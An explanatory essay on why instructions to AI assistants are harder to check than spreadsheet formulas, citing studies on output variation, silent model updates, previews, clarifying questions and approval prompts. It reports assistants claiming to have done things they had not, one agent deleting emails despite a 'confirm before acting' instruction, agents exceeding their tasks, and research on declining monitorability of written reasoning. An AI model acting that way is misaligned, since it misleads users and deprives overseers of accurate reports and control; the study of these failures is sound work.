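A spreadsheet formula is easier to check because its text contains all of its logic, it gives the same result for the same input, it depends only on the cells it names, and it stays the same until someone edits it. An instruction to an AI assistant has none of these properties in full, so the designer can know every word of her instruction and still not know what the assistant will do with her next invoice.

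Excel now has a function that puts the difference inside a single cell. Suppose she pastes the text of a document into B2 and types:

`=COPILOT("Is this a credit note? Answer yes or no", B2)`

Excel sends the question and text in a COPILOT formula to a language model, though the formula looks like any other and shows its input. Microsoft's *COPILOT Function* warns that "formula results may change over time, even with the same arguments". Microsoft advises using ordinary formulas for any calculation that has to be accurate or repeatable.

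### Behaviour that isn't in the instruction

Someone who knows the FILTER function can tell from the designer's formula that it leaves out credit notes and ignores currency, but can't tell from her instruction how an assistant will handle either.

When Yang and colleagues left a requirement out of a prompt, accuracy on that requirement fell by 22.6% on average, but by as much as 93.1% in some cases. A reader can't tell from the prompt which omissions matter. For 65% of the requirements, at least one combination of model and prompt reliably met the requirement when it was unstated.

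### Different results from the same request

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, gave agents built on 15 models the same general research and customer service tasks five times each. Where they could, the researchers turned off the setting that makes a model vary its choice of words.

The consistency score is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. All the models scored low, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones.

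A wrong formula would get a perfect score on this measure because it fails every time, but a constant failure is easier to catch. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on each attempt, a person who tries it once will probably be satisfied, although the chance of five successes in a row is 33%.

In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini, an older small model, produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with the same prompt at its least random setting. The outputs still shared most of their words, so many of the differences may not have affected the meaning.

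The best recent evidence from ordinary chatbots is Vasilyev's (2026) *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*. For 30 days in September and October 2026, he asked five chatbot set-ups (one Mistral, one Gemini and three Claude) to rate the effects of 40 presidential actions, from −5 to +5, and of 15 possible reforms. He ran each prompt twice in a row every day.

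The two scores for an action differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average, depending on the chatbot. They had opposite signs in less than 1% of pairs for the Claude set-ups, 2.3% for Mistral and almost 4% for Gemini. These judgements are fairly stable. Sorting invoices is a different task, but even a 1% reversal rate would matter to someone who expects the same list every time.

### Inputs the user can't see

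The cells a formula names can depend on other cells, so its inputs may be tedious to trace, but Excel lets the user follow the whole chain. Besides the user's request, an assistant's answer can depend on earlier conversations, search results, its tools, and a system prompt (instructions from the provider that the user normally doesn't see). The provider may also send different requests to different models.

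*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) audited what nine AI companies disclose about changes to their models. Abraham and Bucknall left out the content of system prompts because outsiders can't inspect the ones in use, and routing because none of the companies reveals it in its responses. Some companies publish system prompts, and Vasilyev could look up Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5. But Abraham and Bucknall found no public way to verify that a published description matches what a company is running.

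Even inputs the user can see may have unexpected effects. Vasilyev shuffled his list every day, and scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day. He thinks the new order was the most likely cause, since one more day of news should hardly change a judgement about something that happened years ago. If the designer's assistant reads 30 invoices together, its decision about one might therefore depend on the others, whereas her FILTER formula tests each row separately.

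Rabanser and colleagues also reworded instructions without changing their meaning, as in "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". Many models were sensitive to the rewording, but most coped well with changes to date formats or the order of data fields. Formulas are often sensitive to format instead, as with the number stored as text that most people missed in Anderson's spreadsheet.

### Changes behind the same name

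Vasilyev found three changes in the chatbot services during his 30 days. His prompts stayed the same apart from the order of the items.

| Chatbot | When its answers changed | How they changed | What a user could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | From 27 September onwards | Comments on actions grew from 31 to 90 characters on average, and confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5 | A renamed option, and a missing one the next day |
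| Claude Sonnet 5 | Six days in September | Comments were 16% longer, and 4.6% of actions scored zero instead of 2.1% | Nothing, unless they asked the model about itself |
| Claude Opus 5 (two settings) | Five days in September | 8% and 14% of actions scored zero, compared with at most 2.5% on other days | Nothing |

Mistral did mention in its release notes that it was moving accounts to a new system. The move also made the chatbot more consistent, so an unexpected change isn't always for the worse. The evidence about Opus is a little weaker, because Vasilyev picked out the unusual days after seeing the data. But 11 of his 12 measures still differed significantly between all the days before the release of Opus 5.5 and all the days from then on.

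Apart from such jumps, the answers changed slowly. After 25 days, scores from Gemini and the Claude set-ups had moved by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points. Chatbots from different providers differed by more than that on the same day.

Chatbot users have little chance of knowing when a model has changed. Seven of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's audit offer both a chatbot and a service for developers, and none of the seven discloses the exact version behind its chatbot. Developers are somewhat better off, since five of the nine companies document how to request a fixed version. But developers can also miss changes when a model's name stays the same, as "deepseek-chat" did across ten documented releases in 19 months.

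Yang and colleagues found that results on a requirement got worse in 22.9% of their comparisons between model versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

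When an assistant's behaviour changes, it can be hard to tell whether the cause is an update or ordinary variation. In a small manual test for *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every check one day and a version that failed one check the next. The paper suggests an unannounced change to the service, but the model might also have written different code without any update.

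### Why one good result proves so little

When the designer copies `=D2*1.2` down a column, every copy does the same calculation on its own row. If she has checked one copy, the others should be right too, unless a row is unusual, such as an invoice with no tax.

One correct value doesn't prove that a formula is right, as the shop owner found with orders of exactly £500. But she could see from her formula that its behaviour can only switch at 500, so she could check that part with one amount below 500, one above it and 500 itself. An instruction to an assistant doesn't show where the behaviour will switch. The assistant might go wrong on scanned invoices, on long emails, or in no pattern that anyone can find.

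The designer therefore has to treat the assistant's results as a sample. Twenty correct results in a row don't firmly rule out an error rate of 14%, because an assistant with that rate would still produce them about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰). They are also weak evidence of how the assistant will handle later invoices that differ from the first 20, or how it will behave after an update.

People may expect too much of a model after seeing one good answer because they generalise from it as they would with another person. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) measured how people's beliefs about a model changed after they saw how it did on one question. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them, because people misjudged which questions the model could answer. People may have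 become better at judging this since 2024.

### Asking the assistant what it did

A user who can't inspect an assistant can still ask it what it has done or will do. Tang, Shen and colleagues (October 2026) tested how far users can trust the answers in *Empty Commitments*. They sent 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", to four small open-weight models with no tools. These models could act only when the user sent a message, so none could send a reminder the next day.

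In 37.2% of replies, the model promised something it had no way of doing. In another 8.7%, it claimed to have done something it hadn't, such as setting a reminder. These figures come from an automated judge that sometimes flagged acceptable replies. The combined rate is 45.9%, and a correction based on human checks would still leave it at 31.5% or more.

The models did worst on the requests most like standing instructions. When users asked them to remember something for next time, 82% of replies failed in one of these ways. If the designer typed "from now on, leave out credit notes" to such a model, it would probably agree but not retain the instruction. Giving the models a memory tool didn't fully solve the problem, as 10.4% of all replies still claimed to have saved something when the model hadn't used the tool.

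These figures shouldn't be applied to the best current assistants. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in only 4.4% of replies without tools, and made no false claims about its actions in 5,860 replies across all the set-ups. It also judged the replies, including its own, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Just over half of the requests were also written from templates, because the researchers found almost no such requests in old chat logs. The small models failed less often on requests taken from real voice-assistant commands (26.2%).

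Users still report false accounts from more capable agents. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 10.3% of user-reported failures involved an agent misrepresenting what it had done. One agent reported updating 15 files when one of them hadn't changed. Like the Reddit complaints about chatbots, this figure covers only problems people noticed. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026) warns that people could delay getting help if an assistant wrongly claims to have called for it.

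An assistant's description of itself can still give clues that its behaviour has changed. On the six days when Claude Sonnet 5's answers changed, it also gave a different date for the end of its training data. But Claude Opus 5 gave the same date throughout, even on the days when its scores shifted.

Confidence ratings have a similar limitation. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task, and recent models' average ratings were much closer to their success rates than older models' were. But an accurate average doesn't necessarily help a user decide what to check. An assistant that reports 90% confidence for every invoice and gets 90% right is well calibrated, but the user can't use its ratings to find the 10% that are wrong. Newer agents' ratings separated successes from failures better on the customer-service tasks but not noticeably better on the research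 tasks, where some of the newest models did worse.

### What written reasoning reveals

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This seems like the closest equivalent to a formula's text. It may show, for example, that the assistant skipped an invoice because it read "pounds" strictly. But the chain of thought can leave out part of how the model reached its answer.

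OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (late 2026) examines how well models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what they write when they do. It concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, although it calls both measures imperfect.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked several properties that let people catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

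Written reasoning still has some value. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors did better when they could read an agent's reasoning than when they saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually more revealing. All this research is about catching serious misbehaviour, which isn't the designer's main concern. The reasoning may help her explain a mistake she has already found, but she still has to check which invoices went out.

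### Where an assistant is easier to check

In practice, formulas are harder to inspect than this comparison suggests. A spreadsheet shows values instead of the formulas behind them, and people who read the formulas still miss about 40% of the errors. Someone who has never learned what FILTER does can't check the designer's formula, but she can read the instruction "send my accountant every invoice over 500 pounds" and ask whether it covers credit notes.

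The designer can ask the assistant the same question. If it answers that it would send credit notes too, she has found an omission that her formula would never have revealed. She can also paste in a real credit note and see what the assistant does with it. Either test can show her something she forgot to specify, though neither guarantees what the assistant will do next month.

Variation between runs can also show which cases are worth checking, such as an invoice that an assistant includes on one run and leaves out on the next. Vasilyev recommends checking important judgements with more than one chatbot and on more than one day. He also points out that models trained on similar data may share the same errors. If the designer's instruction never mentions credit notes, two assistants could easily both send them.

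Where the task follows a fixed rule, she can ask the assistant to write a formula instead of making the decisions itself. The formula may contain a mistake, but she or a colleague can read and test it, and it won't change when the provider updates the model. A formula can't read a PDF, so the assistant could first fill in a table with each invoice's total, its currency and whether it is a credit note. She could check those entries against the invoices, save them as ordinary values, and use FILTER to apply the 500-pound threshold.

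## Does making an assistant's behaviour visible reduce misspecified instructions?

Seeing an assistant's behaviour helps people correct some of its misreadings and can lead them to state their wishes earlier. There is much less evidence that it helps them notice what they left out, and some displays have made people more confident without making them more accurate. Nobody seems to have tested whether end users write better standing instructions when they can see what those instructions will do.

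An assistant can restate the instruction, present a plan, try the instruction on past cases or ask clarifying questions before it starts work. During the work, it can keep a log or ask for approval. Most studies of these features gave participants a task to carry out, so they are better evidence of whether people catch an assistant's mistakes than of whether people catch omissions in their own instructions.

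### Restating the instruction

The designer's assistant could answer "send my accountant every invoice over 500 pounds" with "I'll forward each email that has an invoice for more than £500 before tax". She never mentioned tax, so "before tax" shows her a decision the assistant made. The restatement doesn't mention credit notes, so she would still have to think of those herself.

In *What It Wants Me To Say* (2023), a model wrote hidden code for each request about a spreadsheet, and the software translated the code back into steps in plain language that people could reuse and change. One task was to count the Super Bowls that New Orleans had won, but the code sometimes counted the games played there instead. The steps mentioned the "Host City" column, so one participant saw the mistake immediately and told the system to use the "Winner" column.

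Twelve people saw these restated steps, and another twelve got general advice about writing prompts. Everyone succeeded at every task, so the study could hardly have shown an improvement in accuracy. The people who saw the restatements needed slightly more attempts on average, though the difference wasn't significant. They recognised a partly correct answer and built on it 19 times, compared with seven times in the other group. They also said the restatements made them trust the results more.

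*Dango* (2025) found a clearer benefit. In its experiment, 38 students each used three versions of a tool that writes scripts to clean up data tables. About a third of the students had little or no programming experience.

| What the tool showed | Attempts per task | Average time | Confidence, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary of the script | 2.00 | About 6.3 minutes | 5.31 |
| Steps that the student could edit | 1.66 | About 5.1 minutes | 6.18 |
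| Editable steps and clarifying questions | 1.43 | 3.5 minutes | 6.34 |

The researchers counted a new attempt whenever a student handed in a wrong script or started again. Students therefore found out when they were wrong, but the designer might not find out. With the second and third versions, all the students eventually wrote a correct script, so their higher confidence was justified.

In the first version, a language model wrote the summaries and could describe the script wrongly. In the other two, fixed rules produced the steps directly from the script. An assistant that sorts email usually has no script to translate, so its restatement is also written by the model and may not match what the model does with the next email.

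A formula doesn't have this problem. Suppose the assistant adds a spreadsheet column that marks which invoices to send. ColDeco, a tool described in *Co-audit* (2023), would let the designer split that column into helper columns, such as one for the total including tax and one for whether it passes £500. Each helper column is described in plain language. If an invoice is missing from the list, she can look along its row for the column with the wrong value, without reading any code.

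Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, cite earlier research in which helper columns made people better at diagnosing errors. Their own results are less encouraging about prose explanations. Ten marketing and sales professionals read plain-language accounts of eight AI analyses. The researchers warned them on every task that the AI often made mistakes and offered a bonus to the best performers. The participants still missed many serious flaws, including some that nobody found.

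In one task, the AI was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. In a second study, eight of nine people noticed when the explanation came in separate steps, but only four of nine did when each step also listed two alternatives. This was the only flaw that the steps made much easier to find.

People were worse at noticing what an explanation left out. Most missed that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, although they all worked in marketing, sales or business development. A restatement that leaves out credit notes has the same kind of flaw, so people may miss that too.

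Some people don't read restatements. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026), participants largely ignored GitHub Copilot's summaries of its edits, even while trying to repair code that didn't work.

### Showing a plan before acting

A plan can show where an assistant will look as well as what it will produce. If one step is "check the amount against bank statements", the designer can delete it. This could be useful because the tests of agents showed that assistants rarely ask about a missing constraint.

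*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people doing six everyday tasks with an assistant based on GPT-3.5. The assistant's first plan was correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three. About half of the participants could edit the plans, and the others had to accept them.

Editing improved one of the flawed plans. The task involved two currency trades, but the plan put both into one step. The software carried out only one action per step, so it always missed a trade when people couldn't edit the plan. When they could, only 10% to 13% got the right result, even though a tutorial had explained the one-action rule.

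Editing also damaged plans that were already correct. In an alarm-changing task, 89% to 95% of people got the right result when they had to accept the plan, compared with 75% to 82% when they could edit it.

People were poor at judging the plans, too. Among those who couldn't edit, between 79% and 97% said they trusted a flawed plan, depending on the task and group. Being able to edit the plans did not make people's trust more accurate. GPT-3.5 is very old, and a newer model would produce fewer bad plans. There would then be less to gain from editing, and people could still damage the good plans.

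*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) studied planning in Excel with 24 regular spreadsheet users. Each did two open-ended tasks, such as making a household budget and a personal schedule. For one task they used an ordinary agent, and for the other an agent that asked questions and proposed a plan before changing anything. The table shows the average number of requirements each person stated, including later details about earlier ones.

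| When people stated a requirement | With planning | Without planning |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| In answer to a question | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| After seeing the plan | 0.7 | – |
| After seeing changes to the workbook | 1.3 | 3.1 |

People came up with about the same number of new requirements with or without planning, and their finished workbooks had similar contents. Planning mostly changed when they mentioned those requirements. This effect came much more from the questions than from the plan itself, which only ten of the 24 people changed. The tasks had no right answer, so the researchers couldn't count errors. Participants preferred planning, although it took longer (10.4 minutes instead of 8.8). Microsoft, where the researchers work, has since added the feature to Excel.

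For a household budget, it makes little difference whether someone asks for a chart before or after seeing the first version. Timing matters more with a standing instruction, because the user may not see the results and so might never make the requests that seeing them would prompt. Planning could therefore help more with standing instructions than it did in this study.

People also seem more likely to edit or delete steps in a plan than to add missing ones. In a lab study of *Cocoa* (2024), a tool for planning with an agent, users edited steps 28 times and added 12. In a study by He and colleagues, participants deleted steps 394 times and added them 183 times. If the invoice plan doesn't mention credit notes, the designer has no step about them to edit or delete.

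### Trying the instruction on past emails

Judging a particular case is often easier than stating a rule. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of comment filters, people found labelling examples easiest when they knew intuitively what they wanted but couldn't define it. People who wrote prompts often pasted in comments that their filter had got wrong. The study did not test a preview separately from the rest of the system, and no controlled study seems to have done so for end users' instructions to assistants.

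Suppose the designer's assistant tries her instruction on the ten latest emails with an invoice attached, without sending anything. The emails here are invented.

| Past email | What the assistant would do | What the designer learns |
|---|---|---|
| A printer's invoice for £640 | Send it | Nothing new, since this is right |
| A reminder from the printer, with the same invoice attached | Send it | She needs to exclude duplicates |
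| A photographer's invoice for £450, or £540 with tax | Leave it out | She meant totals including tax |
| An illustrator's invoice for €600 | Leave it out | She needs to mention other currencies |
| A client's reply with the designer's own £1,200 invoice attached | Send it | She meant only invoices she receives |
| Five small invoices for less than £500 | Leave them out | Nothing new |

The preview reveals four gaps in a sentence that looked clear to her. Two of them are visible only because the preview includes the emails the assistant would leave out. If it listed only the emails to be sent, the photographer and the illustrator wouldn't appear, and she would have to remember that they had sent her invoices.

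She doesn't learn how the assistant would handle a credit note, an invoice for exactly £500, or a PDF containing two £300 invoices, because none of the ten emails includes these cases. A list of decisions also can't show whether the assistant would open her bank statements to check an amount, or whether the accountant would receive one email or thirty.

A preview is more likely to reveal a gap when the relevant emails are common. The earlier calculation was for credit notes, which made up 2% of the designer's emails. The table extends it to more common kinds of email, for a preview of ten emails chosen at random.

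| Share of emails | Chance that ten emails include one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 89% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 2% | 18% |

If she gets four kinds of awkward email in these proportions, and no email is of more than one kind, a preview of ten has only about a 3% chance of including all four. The ten latest emails also aren't a random sample. If her suppliers send credit notes only at the end of the year, a preview in June won't contain any.

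Choosing unusual emails on purpose would probably be better. The assistant could pick one from each supplier, those with the largest and smallest amounts, and any that mention the word "refund". The designer would still have only ten emails to read. What You See Is What You Test could mark the parts of a formula that nobody had tried yet, but an instruction in ordinary language has no such list of parts, so neither the designer nor the assistant can tell when the preview has covered everything.

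### Asking clarifying questions

A question such as "Should I send credit notes too?" can raise a case that isn't among the samples. People usually seem able to answer when the question is about their own preferences. Participants in the Excel study answered 88 of the planning agent's 99 questions, and 89% of the students who tried the full version of *Dango* agreed that answering its multiple-choice questions was convenient. The designer may find the credit-note question harder, because the answer depends on what her accountant needs.

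Answering questions may also make people check less afterwards. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for three everyday decisions each, such as renting a flat or buying a lock. Half answered two questions before each recommendation. One recommendation met all the stated requirements, and the other two each broke one.

| | No questions | Two questions |
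|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Confidence in using the reply unchanged, of 100 | 61 | 68 |

The questions raised acceptance of correct replies by 15 percentage points and of faulty ones by 13, so people became hardly any better at telling good replies from bad. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the replies matched people's preferences better. People asked for changes that were a matter of taste in 11% of cases, compared with 19% without questions.

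People were especially likely to accept an error in a part of the reply that a question had covered. In the lock task, for example, the assistant could ask whether they wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend one they could install but that would take two weeks to arrive when they needed it within one. People accepted 60% of replies with errors like this, compared with 43% when no question had covered the part with the error. Similarly, the designer might see that the assistant followed her answer about tax and not notice that it used the wrong threshold.

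It is less clear that people overlooked more errors after answering questions. They pointed out the error in 30% of faulty replies, compared with 38% without questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Some people also noticed an error and accepted the reply anyway. The requests were prewritten and the purchases weren't real, so people might check more carefully when spending their own money.

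### Reading what the assistant did

A log could show the designer that the assistant had opened her bank statements, but only if she read as far as that entry. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors in lists of an agent's steps and felt overwhelmed by long lists. Summaries were shorter but could hide errors. A redesigned display raised people's confidence, especially when they were wrong. This may be because the display put prominent green ticks next to requirements, including some that the agent hadn't met.

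*From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports a better result for VibeTrace, which turns a coding agent's log into a diagram. Participants answered ten multiple-choice questions, each about a different log, and got 95% right with VibeTrace and 76% with the agent's ordinary log. This doesn't contradict the worse results for the other display, because a person answering a multiple-choice question already knows what to look for. The designer wouldn't search the log for bank statements unless she suspected that the assistant had opened them.

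People may check only a small part of a log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers, who relied on spot checks and quick judgements instead of a full review.

People who skip the log depend on the assistant's final message, which can be hard to understand. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) examined 480 replies from eight models working on research and business projects, and judged that 258 (54%) failed the person who had asked for the work. In 222 of these, the agent used a term or reference that the person couldn't interpret, such as a label it had invented for one of its own test runs. In 73 replies, including some of those 222, the agent didn't answer the request.

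The failure rate ranged from 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 82% for Claude Opus 5. Failures were most common after long stretches of work, when the person depends most on the reply. These rates are approximate. The researchers scripted the requests, and the model's judgments of the replies matched those of the majority of five human readers 82% of the time. The projects were quite technical, so a report about invoices would probably contain less jargon.

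Telling the agents that the reader hadn't seen their work made no clear difference. Specific requirements, such as defining every unfamiliar name, reduced failures from 52% to 43% in a subset of the replies. Having a second model rewrite the replies reduced failures to 36%. Jiang and colleagues didn't study clarifying questions, but unexplained names could make those hard to understand too. If the assistant asks the designer whether to "apply rule F2 to CN items" without explaining the terms, she can only guess.

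### Approving each step

Nobody seems to have directly measured how often people approve an assistant's steps without reading them. In the closest study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

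One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action. They allowed 94% of the actions the task required and 40% of the extra ones, and spent about eight seconds on each action. Someone who approved everything without reading would have allowed both kinds equally often, so most of them must have read at least some of the prompts.

The 40% isn't necessarily an error rate, either. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. An approval prompt can draw attention to an action the user never thought to ask for, and she may decide she wants it.

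Reducing the number of prompts didn't make people stricter. For a second group, a model approved some actions automatically and left ten for the group to decide, including all seven extra ones. The group approved 46% of the extra actions.

A third group set rules in advance. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they put off most of the decisions. They then approved 67% of the extra actions they were asked about.

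That percentage leaves out the actions that a "never" rule had already blocked. Of all the extra actions, 60% went ahead, still well above the 40% in the group asked to approve each action. People who wrote rules may have felt protected by them. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Yan later recruited more people for the rules group only.

Some coding agents produce hundreds of prompts in a session, far more than eighteen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The reports show that some people stop reading prompts altogether, but not how many users turn on automatic approval.

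*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) evaluates five commercial agents and finds that the only alternative to repeated prompts is often a review by another model, which users may have little control over. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may repeatedly approve actions out of habit or fatigue instead of trust. Software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals could therefore learn the wrong ones. Some participants described agents that stayed inside the folders they had permission to use but did more than the task required. The designer's assistant could do the same, since permission to read her email covers far more than invoices.

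Checking each step can still help when people know what the right result looks like. In He and colleagues' travel task, the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When the assistant carried out the plan automatically, 3% to 6% of people got the right result, compared with 22% to 23% when they could check and correct each step.

The software also has to enforce the approval. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting emails from her inbox. If the designer writes "ask me about invoices in other currencies", she is relying on the model to follow the instruction. A setting that blocks every outgoing email until she approves it would be more reliable, although she would have to read many more approval prompts.

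### Where confidence rose without accuracy

The studies agree more about how people felt than about whether they made fewer errors.

| Outcome | Improved | Did not improve |
|---|---|---|
| Better instructions | Fewer attempts with editable steps and questions (*Dango*), and requirements stated earlier (Kumar and colleagues) | No fewer attempts with restatements than with general advice (*What It Wants Me To Say*) |
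| More errors noticed | One fairly obvious flaw (Virk and Liu), and details in a log that people had a question about (*From Watching to Steering*) | Omissions from an explanation (Virk and Liu), and errors in a reply after clarifying questions (Zheng and colleagues) |
| More errors corrected | One flawed plan and a badly chosen itinerary (He and colleagues) | Correct plans, which editing made worse (He and colleagues) |
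| Confidence or trust | Higher, along with fewer attempts (*Dango*) | Higher, especially when people were wrong (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*), or higher with little change in judgement (Zheng and colleagues) |

Higher confidence can be useful, because someone who distrusts a correct result wastes time checking it. But a study has to report separately how often people accept correct and wrong results. Suppose an assistant is correct 90% of the time, and a new display raises acceptance of all its results from 60% to 80%. Out of 100 results, people would accept 18 more correct ones and two more wrong ones. They would probably be more satisfied and finish sooner, even though they were no better at spotting errors. For the designer, the two extra mistakes could be a credit note sent as an invoice and a bank statement sent by accident.
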